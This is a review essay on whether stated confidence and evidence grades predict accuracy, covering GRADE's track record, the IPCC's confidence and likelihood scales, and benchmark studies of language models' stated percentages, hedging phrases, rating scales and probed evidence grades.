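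The shortfall for high grades is weak evidence, because only 17 of the 160 sets received that grade. If 12 of 17 estimates are stable, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 90%, which includes the expected 86%. The evidence that the lowest grade is too pessimistic is stronger. The interval for that grade was 33% to 74% under the strictest definition, and it lay entirely above the expected range under the other two. In *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a shorter account of the study, Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that the grades generally seemed too low.

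The choice of evidence may have contributed to that result. All 50 bodies of evidence eventually reached a high grade, so the study leaves out questions on which the research stayed poor or contradictory. Early estimates on those questions may have been less stable. The final estimates also included the early trials, which makes the early and final estimates more likely to agree.

Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, used grades that Cochrane reviewers had assigned in their normal work. Among reviews published between January 2016 and May 2021, they found 207 pairs of an original and a later update with grades they could compare. They report that the odds of changing were 2.1 times higher for low and very low grades than for moderate and high ones. This figure appears to be the number of upgrades divided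 by downgrades, since the pairs with usable effect sizes included 33 upgrades and 16 downgrades. If so, it depends partly on how many reviews started at each level. A clearer result is that 9 of 39 very low grades rose to moderate or high, while no moderate or high grade fell to very low.

The team also compared estimates of treatment effects by dividing one odds ratio by the other for each pair of reviews, so that 1 means no shift. The average was 1.02 when the grade rose, 1.02 when it fell and 1.01 when it stayed the same. Estimates from poorly graded evidence were therefore not systematically higher or lower than later ones. But the interval for the 16 downgrades ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so the study could have missed a large difference. Averages can also hide shifts in opposite directions. When the team ignored direction, the typical estimate moved by a factor of 1.12 after an upgrade and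 1.21 after a downgrade.

A 2024 follow-up by Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues is a better test of prediction, because it sorts reviews by their original grade. It covers 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials, updated in the same period. The last two columns below cover estimates that kept both their direction and their level of statistical significance:

| Original grade | Reviews | Unchanged | Share |
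|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 31 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 21 | 75% |

High-grade estimates held up much better than the rest, but very low ones did as well as moderate ones. These counts give an AUROC of about 0.60, close to the result from the 160 sets. The better record for "high" may partly reflect the different test, which did not require the effect size to stay similar. It may also reflect the amount of data, since one more trial barely changes an estimate already based on thousands of patients.

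So trained reviewers can follow explicit rules and still produce grades that only weakly predict which estimates will last. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that one cause is that GRADE adds up different kinds of problem. Earlier research found that trials without double-blinding exaggerated benefits by 13% on average, so that flaw tends to push estimates toward larger benefits, while imprecision can push them either way. If one body of evidence loses a level for lack of blinding and another loses a level for imprecision, readers who see only the grades can't tell which kind of error to expect.

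### Stability, truth and thresholds

An estimate can be stable but wrong if every study of a treatment has the same flaw, because each new study will repeat the error. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that they use stability as a substitute for truth, because researchers can rarely determine a treatment's true effect.

A large body of observational research suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it for that reason. Better evidence from a randomised trial then pointed the other way. More observational studies with the same bias might have left the original estimate unchanged, and a test of stability would then have counted that estimate as a success. GRADE would have initially rated the observational evidence low, which was the right warning. But the tests of GRADE rely almost entirely on randomised trials,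 so they don't measure the benefit of separating trials from observational studies. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues accept that GRADE may do better at that task.

A second objection is that both tests may measure the wrong thing. In 2017 the group that maintains GRADE revised its account of what reviewers are rating. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, including Gartlehner, wrote in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* that a grade expresses certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range, not that the estimate is exactly right.

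Their example is an imaginary drug that prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and has no serious side effects, doctors might recommend it for any reduction above 0.5%. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so the certainty is high. If the drug also causes heart attacks in 0.5% of patients, and doctors want a reduction of at least 1% before they recommend it, part of the interval lies below that threshold. The certainty then drops to moderate, although the evidence on strokes is the same.

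The size of the effect matters too, because evidence for a very small effect can be graded "high". Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss trials of longer anti-clotting treatment after patients receive an artery stent. The longer treatment led to an estimated 2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year, with an interval of 0 to 4. A reviewer could have high certainty that this effect is small. A panel writing treatment guidelines would give the same result a lower grade, because it would recommend the longer treatment if there were no extra deaths but not if there were 4.

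On this account, a tester should check whether later evidence stays on the same side of the threshold. If the estimated stroke reduction fell from 1.3% to 0.9%, the conclusion would hold with a threshold of 0.5% but reverse with a threshold of 1%. Hultcrantz and colleagues therefore want reviewers to state the threshold or range they used. Otherwise "high certainty", like "high confidence" in an intelligence report, is hard to test because readers can't tell exactly what the author was certain of.

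### The climate panel's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) explain how the panel's author teams should choose a confidence level. A team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then rates agreement as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

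The guidance has no formula for this last step. More evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence, but two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give those two ratings without a confidence level. They must also describe their reasoning in the chapter, so readers can check there whether "medium confidence" reflects limited evidence or disagreement. Readers often can't tell which from a single confidence level in an intelligence report.

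The other scale is for likelihood, and authors use it when they can estimate a probability. Its terms resemble those of US intelligence analysts but have different ranges:

| Climate panel's term | Climate panel's range | Closest US intelligence range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 45–55% |
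| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an outcome with a probability of 85% "very likely", while climate authors call it "likely". The climate panel's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. In the earlier example of two coins, the phrase would suit the coin that had been tossed 1,000 times, while an author would describe the evidence on the untested coin as limited. Authors normally need high or very high confidence in a likelihood before they give it, and can then leave the confidence level unstated. This avoids most cases of the puzzling combination of near certainty and low confidence.

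Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence levels as probabilities, so a tester has no official figure to check calibration against, as with the intelligence agencies' confidence levels. A tester could still, in principle, check discrimination, meaning whether findings with higher confidence hold up more often. But authors are supposed to reserve low and very low confidence for subjects of major concern, so the tester would have relatively few such findings to compare.

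Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, studied how IPCC authors from different disciplines interpret the two scales. Their survey can show whether authors mean the same thing by "high confidence", but not whether their high-confidence findings are more often correct. To test that, a researcher could take findings from an old report and check which ones later reports kept, much as Gartlehner and colleagues did with medical trials. Like theirs, this test would measure stability rather than correctness, so a mistake that climate scientists continued to share would count as a success.

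## Benchmark tests of stated confidence against correct answers

Since at least 2022, researchers have checked language models' confidence, usually expressed as a percentage, against answer keys. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on arithmetic problems and concluded that a model can learn to state well-calibrated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), concluded that large models can judge fairly well which of their answers are right, but they measured confidence from token probabilities, not from what the models wrote. Tian and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found that chat models' written figures were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that the models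 they tested mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, well above their accuracy, although more capable models did better. Since then, many companies have restricted access to token probabilities, so outside researchers often have only stated confidence to work with. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and the best of them state confidence that is informative on some tests and very inaccurate on others.

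### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including true/false trivia, science trivia, reading passages from the SAT and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In most sets, the model wrote brief reasoning, an answer, and the probability that the answer was correct. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

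That average hides errors in both directions, as the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 show:

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4: stated | Claude Sonnet 4: right | o3: stated | o3: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 71% | 45% | 82% | 97% |
| True/false trivia | 92% | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading passages | 83% | 99% | 76% | 98% |

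Claude Sonnet 4 was far too confident on the logic puzzles and too cautious on the reading passages. It also stated more confidence on the true/false trivia than on the passages, although it did much better on the passages. A user who relied on its stated confidence to compare the two would put more trust in the less reliable answers. The logic result rests on just 86 questions, because the team kept only those that every model answered in a usable form.

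These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a new test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model an American's sex and current age, then ask it to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If it guesses 78 for a man of 25, with a margin of five years, the correct probability is the chance that such a man dies between 73 and 83. The team calculates this from US government life tables by multiplying the chance of reaching each age in the range by the chance of dying at that age, then adding the results.

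With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It occurs when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. If a model's confidence did not change at all, its overconfidence would rise by one point for every point of added difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, nearly matched this with a rise of 0.996 points. The rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.092 points.

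The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found clear signs of specific values from the tables in more than 70% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.04, so memorisation can't explain the whole advantage.

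A label with a fixed cut-off would also show the hard-easy effect. If a developer prints "high" whenever a model states at least 80%, the label will tend to overstate accuracy in difficult subjects and understate it in easy ones. Michael and colleagues can't say whether words would do better than numbers, because they left out the 54 cases in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Their plan had no rule for scoring these answers.

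### Frontier models on private questions

Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its accuracy and distort its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping its 200 new multiple-choice questions private. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require precise calculation, and the third group asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The last group asks about things meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The team put the questions to 15 frontier models three times, asked for a probability with each answer, and used the Brier score as the main measure.

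The table shows selected results. The fourth column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The last column shows how much of that error the model's own confidence figures removed.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one fixed confidence | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
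| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | None (48% more error) |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. By Brier score alone, this is a weak claim. Claude Opus 4.6 leads only before rounding, and both models' scores varied from run to run by more than the difference between them. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The last column supports the claim better, since Opus matched Gemini's score with fewer correct answers because its confidence was more informative. The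 contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearer still. They were about equally accurate, but Sonnet's figures removed about a third of the error and Gemini 2.5 Pro's removed none. The Gemini figures did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they were so badly calibrated (an ECE of 0.198, compared with 0.096 for Sonnet) that this cancelled the benefit.

Among the best results, Opus's stated confidence removed 44% of the squared error, compared with at most 6% for the three labels in the worked example with 200 answers. Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Flash-Lite, which had the worst score, stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence for nearly all its answers, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence.

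The test is small, with only 50 questions in each group, and the human baseline comes from a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, so the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the author intended. Some models refused to quote from copyrighted books, and the team scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

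### Whether a phrase keeps its value

Most chatbots express doubt in words. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a phrase, or marker, as the share of correct answers among those in which the model uses it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes/no questions and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase has a value of 64.5% for that model and dataset. Because there were so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 47% to 79%. This is a generous test, because a model can use "perhaps" for its most accurate answers and still pass, as long as it does so consistently.

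The team asked seven models to include one such phrase in every answer, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. Averaged over phrases, the standard deviation of a phrase's value across the datasets was 23.4% of its mean. The team gives no separate figures for "fairly confident", but if that phrase varied by the average amount and answers containing it were right 70% of the time overall, they would typically be right about 54% of the time on one dataset and 86% on another. For GPT-4o, whose phrases varied least, the same calculation gives 59% and 81%.

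The main analysis includes any phrase that a model used at least ten times, and results for rare phrases would vary by chance. But with a minimum of 100 uses, the average variation was still 23.9%, so chance is not the main cause. Difficulty is a better explanation, because the accuracy of answers given with a phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The models use the same phrases on hard and easy datasets, but those answers are right less often on the hard ones, much like the hard-easy effect in the percentages.

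The phrases mostly did not keep the same order across datasets either, so readers can't assume that "pretty sure" answers are right more often than "likely" ones. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and even the best model reached only 0.37. Liu and colleagues also criticise models for rarely using any phrase that was right less than 10% of the time. This seems unfair, because all the questions offered a choice of answers and even a blind guess would usually do better than 10%.

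Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but valued phrases differently. They scored each phrase by how rarely a model's other attempts at the same question contradicted the sentence that contained it. For most models, the rank correlation was at least 0.68, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. However, a model that repeats the same mistake every time scores as fully confident by this measure, so a stable order here doesn't mean that the phrases track correctness.

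Liu and Cohan also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, which accounted for much of the stability. When they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, though it held up for one very small model. So the distinction between hedging and not hedging carries over to new subjects better than the distinctions among hedges. If labels behave the same way, "high" may have a fairly stable meaning while "medium" and "low" swap order, but neither study tested those three words.

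### Hedges and percentages on the same questions

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence expressed in thousands of hedged sentences, such as "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20", and trained a small program to predict the rating of a new sentence. They then asked models the same factual questions in three ways: with no mention of confidence, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and with a request for confidence as a percentage. The table gives some of the AUROCs on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which GPT-5 mini was right only about 20% of the time.

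| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Without an instruction to hedge, the wording of most models' answers barely indicated whether they were right. Adding the instruction improved the AUROC of every model Tao and colleagues tested, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it also reduced the ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. So an ordinary answer may sound equally sure throughout even when the model could have separated its better answers from its worse ones. More reasoning before the answer also helped, at least for GPT-5.

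Of 11 models, five separated right from wrong answers better with hedges, five did so better with percentages, and GPT-5 mini did equally well with both. All the OpenAI models did at least as well with percentages as with hedges. Three of the 11 models also answered two easier sets of questions, and they did better with percentages in five of the six comparisons.

The AUROCs also count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model that responds to the instruction by writing "I don't know" more often can raise its score without choosing its hedges any better. This may explain some of Claude Sonnet 4's improvement. The three columns also don't rate exactly the same answers, because the models wrote new answers each time.

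### What happens when the wording changes

A confidence label would be of little use if a small change in the prompt turned "high" into "medium". In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models with ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answers had the same meaning, the stated confidence barely changed. Its standard deviation was typically one or two percentage points on the two datasets with full results in the main text.

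The stated confidence also barely changed when it should have, which makes this steadiness less reassuring. The team had each model answer every question ten times with some randomness, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the stated confidence in the most common answer with that in the least common one. If a model gives two different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, so a useful confidence figure should usually differ between them. After allowing for the ordinary variation between answers with the same meaning, the difference was only about 3 points on science questions and 7 points on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

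A model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend much more on the question than on the answer. Standard measures can fail to show this. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that was given the difficulty of each question but not the answer. Its AUROC was 0.83 and its ECE was 0.01, which would be excellent results for a real model. Such an estimator is useful for deciding which questions to check, but it would rate both of two contradictory answers to an easy question "high".

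The team in this study reworded only the instructions and kept the question the same, so the results don't show how confidence would change if the question were leading or the user expressed doubt.

### Small open models and frontier models

Stronger models usually do better on these tests. Among the seven models that Liu and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones used phrases whose values varied less between datasets (a correlation of −0.88) and whose order was more consistent (0.75). The percentages from Mistral 7B, a small open model, had an ECE of 24.5%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-4o. On the logic puzzles in Michael and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B stated 89% confidence and was right 34% of the time, while o3 was underconfident.

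Neither a recent release date nor high accuracy guarantees useful ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test and had by far the worst score, behind older models from the same company. GPT-5's hedges were less informative than those of Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, even when both were told to hedge.

The worst findings about confidence expressed in words come largely from older or smaller models. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested anything stronger than GPT-4o, so frontier models' phrases may keep their order better, and their confidence may depend more on the answer. The more recent tests of frontier models against answer keys mostly use percentages. Companies have since released stronger models than any described here.

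### Three labels or a percentage

In principle, three labels can't carry more information than the percentages behind them, and how much they lose depends on the cut-offs. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. If a developer divides the scale into equal thirds and shows only "low", "medium" or "high", the AUROC falls slightly, to 0.80. But if "low" covers everything up to 10%, "medium" covers 10% to 20% and "high" covers the rest, it falls to 0.66, because 80% of answers are then labelled "high".

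Real models tend to reuse a few percentages, so converting these to high, medium and low ratings loses less information than if they were spread evenly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three numbers made up more than 78% of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those.

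The models used little of the percentage scale. Their confidence ratings had an entropy, a measure of variety, of 0.95 to 1.88 bits, compared with 6.66 if they had used all 101 numbers equally often. Four of the six models showed less variety than three labels used equally often, which would give 1.58 bits. The percentages still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

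This suggests that much of the precision in a figure such as 95% is false, but a coarser scale is not necessarily better. Dai and Wang repeated the questions with scales of different lengths and measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers relative to how well they could, given the model's performance on the questions. A score of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the available information.

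| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Every model did significantly better with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale, and the shortest scale, with six steps, gave all of them the weakest separation between correct and incorrect answers. This suggests that 100 steps are more than models can use and six are too few.

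The case against short scales is weaker than it appears in the table because of how Dai and Wang calculate the score. They count a rating as confident only if it lies above 90% of the scale's length, or above 95% in a second version. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 qualifies, so the score ignores any difference between a 1 and a 4. The short scale might do better on a measure such as AUROC, which uses every level. The benefit of the 0–20 scale may not hold generally either. *I-CALM* (2026) compared several number formats, including 0–20, for GPT-4o mini on PopQA and found similar results with all of them, although this comparison covers only one small model and one set of questions.

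There is little evidence on the labels "high", "medium" and "low" themselves. Dai and Wang tested a numerical scale that defined only its two ends, and a model may not use "medium" the same way it uses 3 out of 5. Tao and colleagues tested free-form hedging, which can express many more degrees of confidence than three labels. To settle the matter, researchers would need to have frontier models rate the same fixed answers twice, once in percentages and once as high, medium or low, and compare the AUROCs.

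Liu and colleagues made the closest comparison of calibration by asking their seven models for percentages as well as phrases. They gave each phrase the accuracy it had on one part of a dataset, then tested that value on another part. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.2% for phrases, about half the 16.6% for percentages, although GPT-4o's percentages were slightly better than its phrases. The comparison favours the phrases, because the team set their values from the model's past results but took the percentages at face value. When they applied the phrase values to a different dataset, the average error rose to 17.7%, and six of the seven models had a higher error with phrases than with percentages. A developer can therefore give labels reasonably accurate values by checking them against known answers, but has to check again when the subject changes.

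## Models' evidence grades compared with experts' grades

To test whether a model can tell strong evidence from weak, researchers take claims that experts have already graded, hide the grades, ask the model to grade the claims itself, and count how often the two grades match. An answer key isn't enough for this test, because researchers can use it only to check whether the model's confidence tracks correctness.

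In some of these tests, the model sees only one sentence and has to grade the evidence from what it learned in training or from the sentence's wording. In others, it can read the research or an expert summary of it, much as a GRADE reviewer would. The researchers supply the claim in both cases, so the task differs from that of a chatbot rating the evidence for its own answer.

### Clinical claims from six sources

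The largest test is by Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. It covers 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Twelve are general models, six are adapted to medicine, and four are trained to reason at length. The 45,134 claims come from six public sources:

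| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force, on screening and prevention | 122 | The panel's letter grades |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, on public health programmes | 224 | The panel's findings |
| Medical reversals, practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | How strong the evidence seemed before the reversal |
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | A program's estimate of each trial's risk of bias |
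| Evidence Inference, findings of single trials | 19,670 | No grade |
| EBM-NLP, abstracts of trials | 4,853 | No grade |

Tayebi Arasteh converted the grades to one scale of high, moderate, low and very low. For the Preventive Services Task Force, grade A became high, B moderate, C low, and both D and I very low. Community programmes were rated high if the panel recommended them on strong evidence, moderate if it recommended them on sufficient evidence, and low if the evidence was insufficient. Reversals kept their earlier grade, which was nearly always high. In Trialstreamer, the quarter of trials with the best risk-of-bias scores were rated moderate, the middle half low, and the worst quarter very low.

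These are only loosely expert grades, because 96% of the 20,611 graded claims come from Trialstreamer, which uses a program to rank single trials rather than a panel to weigh all the research. The task force's letter grades also fit poorly, because they rate recommendations rather than evidence. The task force gives a D when it has at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. It gives an I when the evidence is insufficient to decide. The common scale converts both to "very low", so a model that correctly reported good evidence against a D-grade service would be marked wrong.

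### Stated grades and recovered grades

Each model received a claim and an instruction to rate the strength of the evidence with one of the four grades. A second version of the prompt added eight graded examples. Tayebi Arasteh excluded models that gave a readable grade for fewer than half the claims or used one grade for more than 80% of them. That left 16 models for the prompt without examples and 15 for the prompt with them.

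Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether the grades could be predicted from activity inside the models. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple statistical formula trained to predict something from those numbers without changing the model. This probe used the activations at the last word fragment of each claim. Tayebi Arasteh trained it on 14,425 graded claims, used a separate set to choose the best layer for each model, and ran the final test on 3,093 further claims.

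For each claim, the probe gives a probability for every grade. To get a single score, Tayebi Arasteh numbers the grades from 1 to 4 and averages the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If very low counts as 1 and high as 4, a claim with probabilities of 0.1 for very low, 0.5 for low, 0.3 for moderate and 0.1 for high scores 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.4.

The table gives the result for the median model:

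| Measure | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grades matched | 22.2% | 21.8% | 47.1% |
| Rank correlation with the grades | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Tayebi Arasteh compares the first row with the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades, but the grades are not equally common. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 are low, so answering "low" every time would match 48.5%, slightly more than the typical probe. Only three of the 22 probes beat that by half a point or more. Always answering "high" would match 2.5%, because no Trialstreamer claim can have that grade. The probe could learn these proportions from its training claims, while the models were given at most eight examples, two of each grade. The gap of about 25 points is therefore weak evidence of whether the probes or the models judge evidence better.

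The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because they depend on the order of the grades, not on how often each one occurs. They show almost no relation between the models' stated grades and the assigned ones, which supports half of the paper's conclusion. The probes' AUROC, averaged over the four grades, had a median of 0.72, so the activations contained some information about the assigned grade.

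These results don't show that the models are unable to judge evidence. One example claim, graded very low, reads "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". That sentence doesn't indicate how well the researchers ran the trial, so an expert who saw it alone would also have to guess. The study didn't have people do the same task, so it can't show how much worse the models were than people.

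### What the probe detected

Tayebi Arasteh also trained a much simpler classifier that uses only the words and letter sequences in each claim, giving more weight to rarer ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, better than the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the models' activations to the classifier made its results worse. So most of what the probe recovered could be found in the wording of the claims without a language model.

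A claim's wording partly indicates its source, which in turn partly predicts its grade. Reversals make up 77% of the high-grade claims and have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims and 9 for those of the Preventive Services Task Force. The probe's AUROC was only about 0.60 when it separated grades within a single source. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third. Results on new medical topics ranged from worse than chance for excessive alcohol use to perfect for cardiovascular disease, where the probe was probably detecting the source.

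The grades were no easier to recover from larger models. The best result, 0.76, came from the smallest model, and the models trained to reason did worst. This pattern would be less surprising if the probe were detecting vocabulary than if it were detecting medical understanding. Tayebi Arasteh also shifted six models' activations in the direction associated with higher or lower grades. This changed the certainty the models expressed no more than a shift in a random direction did.

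The paper's main finding is that models contain a signal of evidence strength that their answers don't express. Its checks support a narrower conclusion, that a classifier trained on thousands of graded claims can detect wording associated with the grades, and that models don't use this wording as a cue when asked to grade a claim. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the signal to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The AUROC for flagging these claims was 0.69, but a flag that works only on familiar sources and grading systems would be risky in a hospital.

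### Claims whose grade and truth come apart

Strong evidence sometimes supports a false claim, and weak evidence a true one. To see whether the models' activations treat strength and truth as separate properties, Tayebi Arasteh picked out 642 claims that have both a grade and a definite truth label:

| Assigned grade | Truth label | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | False | Lockable boxes for pesticides, to prevent self-poisoning | 396 |
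| High | True | Screening for syphilis in pregnancy | 117 |
| Moderate | True | Screening women of reproductive age for partner violence | 102 |
| Moderate | False | Moving young offenders to adult courts, to reduce violence | 1 |
| Low | True | Statins for people aged 40 to 75 with risk factors | 7 |
| Very low | False | Screening for genital herpes | 19 |

The idea is good, but many of the labels are doubtful. The pesticide claim is supposed to express the belief that doctors held before a trial overturned it, but its text also reports that the boxes did not reduce poisonings in the trial and that this result is a reversal. The text is therefore an accurate account of strong evidence, yet it is labeled false. The labels for the herpes and statin claims are doubtful because they were converted from letter grades. The herpes claim has a D, and the statin claim has a C, which the task force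 gives when it has at least moderate certainty of a small benefit.

There were also too few weak claims known to be true or false, so Tayebi Arasteh added findings from Evidence Inference and graded them all low by rule. If a trial found that vitamin A increases iron in the blood, that claim counts as true, and the same claim with "decreases" counts as false. The final set had 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims graded low, and 117 of each graded high, so that knowing a claim's grade would not help anyone guess whether it was true.

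On the balanced set, the direction in the activations that correlates with the grade did not predict truth at all (an AUROC of 0.50). The same kind of direction had predicted truth well in the original collection (0.84), where grade and truth were correlated. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models represent evidence strength separately from truth. But nearly all the claims graded low in the balanced set are trial findings from one source, and all the claims graded high come from others. The grade could be predicted almost perfectly from the activations (0.999), most likely because the source could be, and there is no reason to expect the source to predict truth in a set built to prevent that. So although evidence strength and truth are distinct in medicine, this test doesn't show whether models distinguish them.

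### Official grades that a model may remember

Newer models do far better when the grade is an official one. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026 on all 142 recommendations that the Preventive Services Task Force had on its website in May 2025. The models graded each recommendation using the task force's own letters. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, matched 122 of the 142 grades (86%). In 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each matched 134 (94%). The weakest model in 2025, Llama 3.3 8B, matched 32%, while answering "I" every time would have matched 41%.

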